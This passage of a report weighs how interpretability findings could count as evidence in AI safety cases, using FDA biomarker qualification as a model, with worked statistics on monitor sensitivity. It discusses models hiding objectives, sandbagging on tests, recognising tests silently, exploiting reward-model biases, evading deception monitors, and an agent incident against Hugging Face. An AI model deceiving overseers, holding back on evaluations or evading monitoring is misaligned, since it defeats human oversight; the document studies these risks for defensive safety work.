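Choosing the clearest graphs is a sensible way to find interesting mechanisms, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are. Suppose a model uses some mechanism on 40 of 100 prompts. The graph is clear on 20 of those 40, perhaps because the transcoder has good features for that mechanism, but on only 5 of the other 60. The model then uses the mechanism on 80% of the prompts with clear graphs, compared with 40% of all prompts.

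| | Prompts | Clear graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the mechanism | 40 | 20 |
| Model does something else | 60 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |

A researcher who looked only at the 25 clear graphs would find the mechanism in 80% of them, twice its true frequency. The model could also have used the mechanism in any number of the 75 unclear cases, so without more information the researcher could conclude only that the model uses it on between 20% and 95% of the prompts. Analyzing more prompts and again keeping only the clear graphs would repeat the error.

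The poetry study by Lindsey and colleagues shows how different the relevant rates can be. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", sometimes become active before it begins the second line. The researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found naturally occurring features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows an injected plan, so it can't be used to estimate how often Haiku plans on its own. The lower figure is an uncertain estimate of that, because the transcoder may lack features for some planned words.

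#### One behavior with several mechanisms

Another case shows why researchers need to sample different forms of a behavior. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had been trained on text claiming that reward models give higher scores for certain odd additions, such as ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Training rewarded some of these additions but not others, and penalized the model for revealing why it made them.

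The researchers found features related to reward-model biases and suppressed them in three situations:

| Behavior | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Ending a list of top law schools with a reminder to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Ending the same list with a reminder to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Recommending chocolate for soup | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

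The first three rows suggest that a shared mechanism causes much of the behavior. But that mechanism was weak in the soup graph. Features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients promoted "chocolate" more strongly, probably because training had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer, since even a small effect can matter when two answers are close.

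Removing only the bias features might therefore leave the model recommending chocolate in other recipes. A researcher who had traced only the poem and the list of law schools would have little reason to expect this.

#### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers can reduce selection bias by writing down their plan before they look at any graphs. The plan needs to define the family of prompts, how they will randomly sample from it, and what results would count for or against the mechanism. They then report every prompt they drew, including those with unreadable graphs. An unreadable graph doesn't show that the mechanism is absent, but it can't count as support either.

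How the mechanism is defined matters as much as the sample. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes Hanna and Ameisen's study of rhyme planning, which has two conditions that could prove a claim of planning wrong. The model has to represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation has to affect whether the model writes it. Without such conditions, a researcher could count almost any rhyme-related feature as a plan.

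Patel and colleagues note that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours, which used to make a random sample slow to annotate. Their automated method costs about 5 cents for a small graph. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, its groups scored about as well as the human ones on automatic tests of interpretability. It did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. Researchers could use it to annotate the whole sample, then check a random subset by hand.

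### Context-of-use statements for attribution graphs

The three statements in this table are illustrations. Each one names a single use, and the evidence becomes more demanding from left to right.

| | Suggesting a mechanism | Explaining one failure | Claiming a general mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative statement | "To suggest how a model completes a sentence, for a researcher who will test the suggestion" | "To explain why a chatbot invented a paper in one recorded conversation, for an engineer choosing a repair" | "To claim that a named model usually answers questions about state capitals by first identifying the state" |
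| Sample of prompts | Any prompts, including the clearest or strangest | The original conversation, close variations, and similar questions that the model answers correctly | A random sample from a defined family, with every result reported |
| Interventions | None before the suggestion, but the researcher must name one that could refute it | Change the suspected cause in the original model and check whether it stops inventing the paper | Suppress and swap the middle step on every prompt, at strengths fixed in advance |
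| Rival explanations to exclude | A wrong feature label or an artifact of the transcoder, before anyone does expensive work | Another cause in the same conversation, or general damage from the intervention | A shortcut, a different mechanism on some prompts, or features that directly promote the answer |
| Limit on unexplained influence | No limit, but the researcher reports the amount | Less than the influence of the proposed cause | One limit for all prompts, fixed in advance; prompts above it don't count as support |

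Current tools are good enough for the use in the left-hand column. Patel and colleagues traced 1,000 completions of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model pick out 10 interesting graphs, and presented two. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. They suggest that the model was planning to name a river. But it may simply associate "North Fork" with rivers, so the next step would be to suppress the river features and see whether the rest of the sentence changes. Selecting two graphs out of 1,000 is acceptable for this use, as long as nobody uses them to estimate how often Gemma plans ahead.

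The middle column requires a causal test but not a random sample of the model's failures. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku seems to have "can't answer" features that are on by default and that other features turn off when it recognizes a name. This may explain a case in which Haiku recognized a researcher's name and then invented a paper by that person. An engineer could test this by suppressing the features for the familiar name, which should reactivate the "can't answer" features and make Haiku decline to name a paper. As a control, the engineer would also suppress unrelated features of similar influence, because a malfunctioning model might also fail to name a paper.

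Because the graphs normally show only active features, the engineer would have to deliberately look for the missing "can't answer" features. Comparing the conversation with one about an unfamiliar name is a good way to find them. A successful test would explain this conversation, but Haiku might invent other papers for different reasons.

The general claim in the right-hand column also needs a definition of "usually". Suppose the researchers take it to mean at least 90% of prompts in the family. If the mechanism passes the tests on all of 29 randomly chosen prompts, they can be 95% confident that it meets this standard. If they allow one failure, they need 46 prompts. An unreadable graph counts as a failure, which makes the estimate conservative.

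The two-step capital questions come closest to meeting these requirements because Patel and colleagues tested 100 prompts. A stronger study would hide the expected answer from whoever groups the features, check for a shortcut, and measure how much of each answer depends on the middle step. Even then, the result would apply only to Gemma-2-2B and questions of that form. In the hidden-goal model, the mechanism weakened when researchers tested another form of the same behavior, so a claim that a model "reasons in steps" would need samples from many kinds of question.

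## When interpretability can count as evidence in a safety case

If researchers are wrong about how Gemma answers questions about state capitals, nobody is harmed. But a developer uses a safety case to justify decisions such as releasing a model. Many of the most important claims in a safety case are that something is absent, such as a hidden objective that would lead the model to cause serious harm.

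A safety case usually separates claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into seven families, including mechanistic evidence (about a model's internal workings), expert judgment, and data from real use. The classification is descriptive, so it does not determine how much an interpretability finding should count. That depends largely on what would happen to the argument if the finding were wrong.

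### Challenging, corroborating or carrying a claim

An interpretability finding needs the least validation when it challenges other evidence. For example, Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cast doubt on a measured misalignment rate of 0%. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater, a doubt that could change the conclusion. A developer that had cited the 0% in a safety case would have to answer the doubt, perhaps by writing tests the model can't recognize, or make a weaker claim. The developer wouldn't need to know how often the steering method misses a flaw, because nobody would be relying on the method to show that the model has none.

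Corroboration is more demanding. Suppose a model has passed its behavioral tests, and the developer cites a deception detector's negative result as a second reason to trust the model. As in the earlier example of two tools applied to the same transcripts, the detector helps only if it catches some of the flaws that the tests miss. The developer therefore needs to know the detector's sensitivity to those flaws, because a high overall sensitivity could come entirely from flaws that the tests would have caught.

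When a finding is the main support for a claim, the claim fails without it, and no other evidence is likely to expose a miss. Some arithmetic shows how much harder this role is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and its tool has a specificity of 95%. If the tool has 60% sensitivity and finds nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes

0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2%

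| Sensitivity | Probability of a flaw after an alarm | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 39% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

An alarm from the tool with 60% sensitivity raises the probability of a flaw almost eightfold, while a clean result cuts it by only a little more than half. Even for the tool with 10% sensitivity, an alarm nearly doubles the probability, but a clean result barely changes it. A mediocre tool can therefore help challenge a safety case even if it is useless for supporting one. How much an alarm raises the probability depends on the false alarm rate. At a specificity of 80%, an alarm from the tool with 60% sensitivity would raise the probability to only about 14%.

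A safety case also has to combine many claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that an AI system can't do serious harm through cyberattacks. All seven components of the fragment must hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If one component rested entirely on an interpretability finding in which the developer was 90% confident, the developer could be at most 90% confident in the fragment, however strong the other six components were.

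Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubt that developers can justify figures as high as 99.3%, particularly for predictions about the future. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might support such figures better than one. This is the best reason to use interpretability for corroboration. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is only 1%. The second argument adds much less if both fail whenever the model hides its intentions well.

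### What safety cases built on behavior leave open

The case for using interpretability in safety cases rests mostly on a limit of behavioral tests. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same record as a model with no hidden objective. Both models are then equally likely to pass, so a developer can't use a pass to distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral tests as sufficient for showing that a model has some capability or for bounding its bias, but not for showing that it has no hidden objective. They call assurance "fragile" when outsiders can't reproducibly check the claim or the evidence doesn't support it, although a fragile claim may still be true.

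Another cited study used a linear probe to measure reasoning models' internal tendency to refuse a request. This tendency dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer. The drop could not be seen from the answer alone. But if the model then complied with a harmful request, the answer would have shown that, so the example is better evidence that interpretability can explain a failure than that it can reveal one.

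#### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation. It cited behavioral tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

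*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They asked how well the tests represented scheming abilities, how clearly the model had failed them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. The results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in the form that matters after deployment. The reviewers did not publish numerical weights because the evidence overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective.

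The reviewers asked early on what the safety case was for, because they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. A context-of-use statement is supposed to make this clear. The purpose also affects how harsh the review should sound. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, but moderate evidence about a set of test tasks might be good enough for a research paper.

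Interpretability could help with some of the problems they found. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, not part of the review.

| Problem in the safety case | What interpretability could add |
|---|---|
| No proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests | Signs that the model recognized a test or held back an answer, if the developer knows how often its tool misses them |
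| Tests of specific tasks support a claim about what the model is able to do | Readings from ordinary use as well as tests |
| No clear statement of whether "the model" includes its tools and long-term memory | Nothing, and researchers wouldn't know in which setup to take their readings |
| Weak support for the assumption that severe harm requires great stealth | Nothing |
| Too little detail about how people would oversee the model | Nothing |
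| No evidence about how the company manages safety during development | A little, if researchers track the model's internal changes during training |

The assumption about stealth, for example, is a problem that no reading of the model's activations could fix. The reviewers point to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither case involved stealth, so even a perfect deception detector would not have flagged either one.

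#### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI now applies safety cases to earlier decisions. On September 29, 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

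Under one of the September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds that block further progress. How a developer measures recognition could decide whether a training run continues. Suppose a model recognizes 30% of its tests but mentions this in its written reasoning for only a third of those. A developer that counts mentions will record a rate of 10%, and the model will stay below a threshold of 15%.

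An internal feature for test recognition might reveal cases where the model recognized a test without saying so. At first, it would be a reason to question the recorded 10%. But if the developer let training continue because the feature was inactive, it would be relying on the tool's sensitivity to unspoken recognition. The developer would have to measure that sensitivity on tests that other evidence showed the model had recognized. Such tests are hard to build because the model's own words are the usual evidence.

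OpenAI puts considerable weight on a model's written reasoning. It considers a model that states an intention to cheat easier to monitor than one that omits it. The September guidelines therefore advise against showing this reasoning to automated graders, because a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to write reasoning that evades monitoring. It makes sense to keep internal features from automated graders for the same reason.

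### A safety case with features as its main support

In 2024, Anthropic sketched three hypothetical safety cases for a future model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and sabotage its developers' tests. One relies mainly on sparse dictionaries. Anthropic published the sketches to get feedback and guide research, and says none of them fully succeeds.

The imaginary developer trains dictionaries on every layer of the model and lists concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas and malign plans. It then searches for matching features by reading their automatic labels and by checking which features become active when it instructs or steers the model to misbehave. The session ends whenever a feature of high concern, such as one for intent to carry out a harmful plan, becomes active. If this happens more than a few times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker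 one.

The developer also uses steering to test whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. It gives the model the same task twice, telling it once that this is a test and once that this is an unmonitored conversation with a real person. Each time, it steers features related to truth so that the model acts as if the statement were true. A model that does much better in the supposedly unmonitored conversation was probably holding back on the test. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used steering for a similar purpose.

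The developer validates its features on three "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In the sketch's hypothetical results, some features of concern activate every time one of these models misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations. Deactivating them prevents the misbehavior, which suggests that they help cause it. Anthropic describes these results as optimistic.

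Even if real experiments turned out this well, they would cover only three kinds of misaligned model. If each kind counts as one case, detecting all three gives a 95% lower confidence bound on sensitivity of 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. Recording thousands of lies from each model would show how consistently the features respond to that model, but would provide much less evidence about how they would respond to a fourth kind.

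The sketch avoids one dispute about sparse dictionaries because it doesn't assume that the features are the model's own concepts. But it does assume that seriously harmful reasoning can't take place without activating the features of concern. This is a claim about completeness, on which dictionaries have a poor record. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had matching features for only about 60% of the London boroughs that the model could list. Forms of sabotage would be harder to list than boroughs, and there would be no independent reference to check the list against.

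### The objections to relying on interpretability

Many critics think the tools are too immature. Dictionary features are worse than simpler methods at detecting known concepts, and attribution graphs often fail on unusual prompts. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability can't yet verify high-stakes claims on its own, but they think the strongest objection is that regulators would be replacing one kind of fragile assurance with another. A probe might give consistent readings without measuring whatever makes the model safe, and the technical detail could make this weak evidence look like a causal explanation.

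#### A pilot with three kinds of evidence

Their answer is a pilot project in which several kinds of evidence have to agree. One example is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. The developer would supply three results:

- a linear probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt asks for such help;
- an activation-patching experiment that finds components without which refusals fall below a set level;
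- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit appeared during safety training and was not there before.

An independent verifier would repeat this work inside secure hardware, using thresholds set in advance and a fixed amount of computing power, and publish the outcome whatever it was. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are already feasible this way for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on the largest models isn't yet practical in secure hardware. If nobody can reproduce such evidence well enough in the pilot, they want governments to ask developers for narrower claims.

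The pilot would produce useful experience, but it has weaknesses as a test of evidence for a release. The probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, on the same scale as AxBench's detection scores, but this doesn't determine its sensitivity at any particular cutoff. If readings in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe that just meets the standard catches only about 50% of positive cases at a 1% false alarm rate, and about 75% at 5%. A safety case would need the sensitivity at the cutoff the developer actually uses.

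The three results could also share a mistake. If they all depend on the same unrepresentative set of prompts, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent findings. The pilot also accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of examples with known answers. This rule suits a claim that a model refuses to help with weapons, but not the absence of a hidden objective, which motivates much of Seth and Sankarapu's argument. That is hard to check this way because nobody has a representative set of models with naturally formed hidden objectives.

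Any such standard also gives developers a reason to train models to pass it. The resulting model could have a refusal circuit that is easy to find but has little effect on refusals in real conversations. Anthropic's sketch addresses this by never using the monitored features in training. Outsiders would need access to training records to confirm that a developer had followed this rule.

#### Safety evidence from outside the model

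Safety engineers have a broader complaint, which applies to both interpretability and behavioral tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety cases for arguing that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong at the point of deployment. "We looked at the features and found no deception" is an argument of this form. Aircraft engineers test their engines, but they justify flying them mainly by the decisions they made throughout design and development to reduce the chance of harm.

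This criticism applies less if developers use interpretability earlier. For example, researchers might find that a round of training has strengthened a feature for recognizing tests, and change the training data before continuing. The safety case could then describe a problem that the developer found and dealt with, and further tests could check whether the change worked. This use requires much less of the tool than claiming that the finished model is free of problems.

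The people who approve a release may also not understand what an interpretability finding means. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers state explicitly that they understand a decision well enough to make it. They would support this claim by showing that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The paper applies the method to two scenarios and designs tests of understanding, but no one has taken the tests yet.

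Their method includes a search for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. The label "deception" on a feature is a good candidate, since it may be true enough for choosing transcripts to read even if the feature doesn't respond to some kinds of deception. For a release decision, an executive should be able to say whether the feature responds when a model misleads people by omission, and what the company knows about the lies the feature misses. If the executive can only repeat that the deception feature was inactive, the finding probably shouldn't affect the decision.

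The critics are right to object to interpretability as the main support for a claim of absence. Their objections have less force when a finding challenges a safety case, since a false alarm usually wastes some time and further tests can expose it. Corroboration is harder to judge because it may add real evidence, but a developer could also run ten tools and cite only the three that found nothing. To prevent this, the developer would have to name its tools in advance and report every result.

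### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers who need flawed models as reference outcomes mostly plant the flaws themselves. In a 2025 audit at Anthropic, several teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data, and they count this as evidence that such audits can work.

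The audit shows that investigators can find a planted objective without knowing it in advance, which is more impressive than detecting a concept someone has already named. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of interpretability. The less successful team lacked data that the others had, and that data alone might have revealed the objective. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some teams the data without the interpretability tools and others the tools without the data. A few teams and one model are also far too few to estimate a success rate.

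Suppose researchers repeat the exercise with 20 flawed models, and a tool finds the flaw in all of them. The 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%. If the models came from only four training recipes, and the tool either finds the flaw in every model from a recipe or in none of them, the bound falls to about 47%.

More recipes would fix that problem, but natural flaws might still differ from planted ones. Researchers plant a flaw with training designed to produce it, which may leave a clearer trace than an objective that forms gradually as a by-product of ordinary training. They also have to think of a flaw before they can plant it, so planted flaws will tend to be ones a safety team would know to look for. A natural flaw may also combine several mechanisms, as even the planted habit of exploiting reward model biases did.

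A tool that catches at least 86% of planted flaws might therefore catch 86% of natural ones, or only 10%. With the 5% prior and 95% specificity used above, a clean result would lower the probability of a flaw to about 0.8% in the first case and 4.7% in the second. If the developer considers the two cases equally likely, it should use their average sensitivity of 48%, which gives about 2.8%. Testing another 100 planted models would make the estimate for planted flaws more precise but would reveal almost nothing about how many natural flaws the tool catches.

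Doctors also have imperfect references, but they at least have patients with real injuries. The closest equivalent for AI developers may be their own security incidents. In July 2026, misaligned OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The September guidelines recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. If a developer also keeps the model that caused an incident, researchers can rerun the recorded sessions and check whether their tool would have raised an alarm.

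Known incidents arose naturally, so they would be more convincing test cases than planted ones. They are also a biased sample, because people noticed them. A tool that flagged every known incident would have shown that it can detect misbehavior that came to light in other ways. The developer would still not know how well the tool detects flaws that have never shown in a model's behavior, which are the flaws the developer most needs it to find.

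### Two illustrative context-of-use statements

The statements below are illustrations, and both concern the same hypothetical tool, a set of dictionary features related to sabotage.

A context-of-use statement for a **corroborating role** could read: "This tool is used to add to the evidence from behavioral tests that found no sabotage by a named model, for a safety team deciding whether to do more testing before release. A clean result does not replace a missing or failed test."

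A context-of-use statement for a tool in the sole-support role could read, "This tool is used to show that a named model has no hidden objective that would lead it to sabotage its developers' work. The result is for an executive deciding whether to release the model."

| Evidence | Corroborating role | Sole-support role | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted flaws | A varied set of planted flaws, including some that behavioral tests miss | The same, with a lower bound high enough for the cost of a bad release | Feasible, but expensive |
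| False alarms | A rate low enough that the team will investigate every alarm | A rate measured on models known to be sound | Easy to measure on harmless transcripts, harder on whole models, since nobody can be sure that a model is sound |
| Detection of natural flaws | Desirable, and the team states that it is unknown | Essential | Missing, apart from what researchers can learn from incidents |
| Completeness | The team lists the kinds of sabotage for which it found no feature | Evidence that harmful reasoning can't avoid the monitored features | Missing |
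| Comparison with simpler tools | The features catch planted flaws that a linear probe misses | The same | Unfavorable on average in published tests of known concepts |
| Separation from training | Nobody trained the model on the tool's readings | The same, with records that outsiders can check | Feasible |
| Reporting | The team names its tools in advance and reports every result | The same | Feasible |

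A developer could meet most of the requirements for the corroborating role with a well-funded study. The comparison with simpler tools may be the hardest to meet, and if a linear probe does better, the developer should name the probe in the statement instead. An alarm from the features would be evidence against the behavioral test results rather than support for them, and the team would have to investigate before citing those tests again.

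The sole-support role fails, but not for lack of data. By the error-cost rule, a developer that considers a bad release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should release only if the probability of a flaw is below about 1%. If that probability starts at 5% and the tool has 95% specificity, the tool needs a sensitivity of at least 82%. Finding 20 of 20 planted flaws gives a lower bound of 86% on sensitivity, so the tool appears to pass.

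A clean result meets the developer's limit only if the planted flaws used to test the tool are a fair sample of natural ones. If the tool catches only 10% of natural flaws, a 4.7% chance of a flaw remains after a clean result, nearly five times the limit. Until researchers show that the sample is fair, the developer needs another justification for releasing the model.

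## Whether a qualified use can carry over to new models, and who would decide

A context-of-use statement for the sabotage features would name one model. If the developer replaces that model six months later, much of the supporting study may have to be repeated. Drug companies rarely face this problem. When a company uses the kidney composite to test a new drug, its volunteers' kidneys work much like those in earlier studies, so the old evidence still applies. In interpretability, the model corresponds to both the volunteer and the kidney, and developers keep replacing it.

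### New uses, new tools and new models

How much evidence carries over depends on what has changed. The table compares three changes, using medical examples from earlier sections where possible. The entries for a new model are an interpretation, because drug regulators have no exact equivalent.

| Change | Medical example | Evidence that may carry over | Evidence that people need again |
|---|---|---|---|
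| New use | Judging individual participants with a kidney composite qualified for groups | The assay's basic performance, and the link between the proteins and injury | Error rates for the new decision and the new participants |
| New measuring tool | Switching from PCR to DNA sequencing | The link between the biomarker and patients' outcomes | The new assay's accuracy and repeatability |
| New model | Moving kidney markers from rats to humans | Reasons to expect the tool to work, and the procedure for testing it | The tool's readings and their link to behavior |

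Friends of Cancer Research wants the FDA to attach the accepted use to the biomarker instead of the assay, so that a company with a better assay could keep relying on the existing clinical evidence. According to Pink Sheet's coverage of a June 2026 briefing on the group's white paper, Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech said a change in technology should require a different level of evidence than a biomarker based on new biology does.

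This works if both assays measure the same thing, and a company has to show that they do. In July 2026, Duke-Margolis, a health policy institute at Duke University, published *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a preliminary list of possible reforms. One is for the FDA to clarify what "bridging" evidence it expects when companies collect data with different assays over time. A simple bridging study measures the same samples with both assays and compares the results.

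Suppose a team trains a new dictionary for an unchanged chatbot and wants to replace its old fraud feature. It runs both features on 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which involve fraud. The old feature catches 90 of the fraudulent transcripts, and the new one catches 60 of those 90. Otherwise they flag the same transcripts. They agree on 99.7% of transcripts, but sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60%. The team therefore has to compare the features on known cases of fraud, which repeats part of the outcome validation that the medical proposal would let it skip.

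That shortcut is unsafe here because a new dictionary means new features as well as a new tool. The team can still reuse its 100 labeled fraud cases, which may be more useful than the old feature.

### What can survive a change of model

Replacing the model causes a more basic problem because the old feature may not work on the new model, even if both models give the same outputs. Suppose a feature measures the activation vector's component along the direction (1, 0). On a deceptive response the vector is (2, 0), so the feature's activation is 2. Another model could rotate every vector at this layer by 90 degrees and reverse the rotation in its later layers. It would give the same output as the original for every prompt, but its vector on the deceptive response would be (0, 2), so the old feature's activation would be 0.

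The two models behave identically and contain the same information, but the feature works in only one of them. Developers who train a successor from scratch have little reason to expect it to represent deception in the same direction as its predecessor, so they will probably need to train a new dictionary or probe and find the relevant feature again.

Fine-tuning starts from the existing model's weights, so an old feature has a better chance of working afterward. But even a modest change can matter if the developer keeps the same cutoff. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at readings above 4, and fine-tuning reduces every reading by 10%. The readings are normally distributed, and their standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.9.

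| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading on deceptive responses | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average reading on honest responses | 2 | 1.8 |
| Deceptive responses flagged | 84% | 71% |
| Honest responses flagged | 2.3% | 0.7% |

Honest responses are easy to collect, so the developer will probably notice that false alarms have fallen by two-thirds. It may conclude that the monitor has improved, although the monitor now misses almost twice as many deceptive responses. Lowering the cutoff to 3.6 would restore both original rates. But the developer needs deceptive responses from the fine-tuned model, or a good substitute for them, to discover that it should lower the cutoff.

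The developer could instead record the feature's activations while the new model reads the old model's deceptive transcripts. This takes few resources and would reveal a change like the one in the table. It might miss a change in how the new model represents its own deception, because reading another model's lies is a different task from lying.

A better substitute is to repeat on the new model the training that made the old one deceptive. The developer can reuse the training recipe, prompts and labeling rules, but has to generate new responses. If the monitor flags all of 59 independent deceptive responses, the developer can be 95% confident that the monitor's sensitivity to this kind of deception is at least 95%.

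#### Findings that carry over better than error rates

Hypotheses about how models work may carry over to a new model even when features don't. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas before naming Austin, and Patel and colleagues found a similar middle step in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from another company. Nobody could have copied Haiku's "Texas" features into Gemma, but the finding in Haiku suggested what to look for, and Patel and colleagues tested it again with interventions on Gemma. That is enough for the lowest level of reliance, suggesting hypotheses.

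Comparisons between methods may also carry over fairly well. Models kept their ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet test set even though they made more mistakes. Similarly, if linear probes beat dictionary features on several models, a developer has a good reason to try a probe on the next one, but still won't know how many deceptive responses that probe will miss.

Evidence for a release claim carries over least well, because it depends on a lower bound on sensitivity. A newer model may be better at hiding its intentions, so the old bound could be too high when the developer most needs it. Similarly, after the FDA accepted kidney markers for use in rats, researchers still had to study the markers in humans.

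### Agreeing on changes in advance

Few developers will write context-of-use statements if every new model version voids them, but the statements offer little protection if any version can inherit the old evidence. To handle the same tension for biomarkers, Friends of Cancer Research suggests that applicants describe the wider uses they expect to seek and agree with the FDA beforehand on the clinical evidence each would need. The idea comes from predetermined change control plans, in which the maker of a medical device specifies future modifications.

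Duke-Margolis go further and list plans that would also cover changes to the assay, the measuring tool and the analysis. For interpretability, such a plan would have to cover changes to the model too. Here is an illustrative one for the monitor in the last example:

| Planned change | Agreed test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes the model on new data | Measure false alarms on honest responses, and sensitivity on deceptive responses made with the old recipes | Recalibrate the cutoff and repeat the test on fresh responses |
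| The developer trains a new dictionary for the same model | Run both features on the same known cases, and count the cases that only the old one catches | Keep the old dictionary |
| The developer trains a new model from scratch | Build a new monitor and repeat the full validation | Release no claim that depends on the monitor |
| Someone trains the model on the monitor's readings | No test, because the statement no longer applies | Find another source of evidence |

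The developer has to write the tests and passing scores before it sees the new model's results. Otherwise a developer under pressure to release could decide that a sensitivity of 71% was close enough to 84%. The fresh responses in the top row also matter, because a cutoff chosen to fit one set of responses will usually look better on that set than on others.

An advance plan can only cover changes that someone has thought of. A developer might, for example, give its model long-term memory without realizing that this affects the monitor. The plan should therefore list the permitted changes, and the context-of-use statement should not cover any others.

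Deciding how broadly to define the permitted changes takes judgment. Duke-Margolis wants the FDA to explain how companies can describe a use specifically enough to guide the evidence without splitting a biomarker into too many narrow uses. It also suggests that the evidence required should depend on how much uncertainty the proposed use leaves. By that standard, a small update might need an afternoon of tests if the model is a chatbot that screens for rude replies, but the full validation if the model could help build weapons.

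### The record of the FDA's qualification program

The benefits of reuse have to justify the burden of qualification. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of that burden, based on an analysis of the FDA's public database. All five authors work for Friends of Cancer Research, which campaigns to change the qualification program, but the underlying counts are the FDA's.

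The white paper's figures come from their analysis. By July 2025, 8 of 61 accepted projects had been qualified, and about half were still at the letter-of-intent stage. Seven of the eight qualifications came before the Cures Act of December 2016, and the other came in 2018. All eight went through the FDA's older process, so after more than eight years, the process Congress created had not yet produced a qualification.

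Eight out of 61 isn't a success rate, because many of the other projects are still under way. The times are more informative:

| Step | FDA's goal | Median time | Projects with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months | 43 |
| Applicants prepare the qualification plan | None | 32 months | 16 |
| FDA reviews the qualification plan | 6 months | 14 months | 13 |

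The longer median for surrogate endpoints, 47 months, comes from only four projects. These figures exclude applicants who are still working on a plan or have given up, because they count only projects that completed each step. The typical wait for everyone who starts may well be longer.

Reviews of letters also seem to have slowed. For the 12 projects submitted after the FDA published its time goals in November 2020, the median review took 13.4 months. The law doesn't hold the agency to any deadline, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*.

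The program has since become more productive, qualifying three biomarkers in the last two months of 2025. The FDA (2026) counted 11 qualified biomarkers and 63 projects in development on January 1. *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026), an AI-assisted trade report, also gives a total of 11 qualified biomarkers at the end of July.

One of the three was GLDH, the marker of liver injury for people with muscle disease. The FDA received the full package for it on December 2, 2023, and C-Path (2025) announced the decision on November 19, 2025, almost two years later. The agency aims to finish such a review in ten months. Another was AIM-NASH, an AI system for assessing liver biopsies, which took five years to qualify. So the FDA can qualify a tool built on machine learning, but the technology may change a great deal while the developer waits.

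#### The FDA's reply

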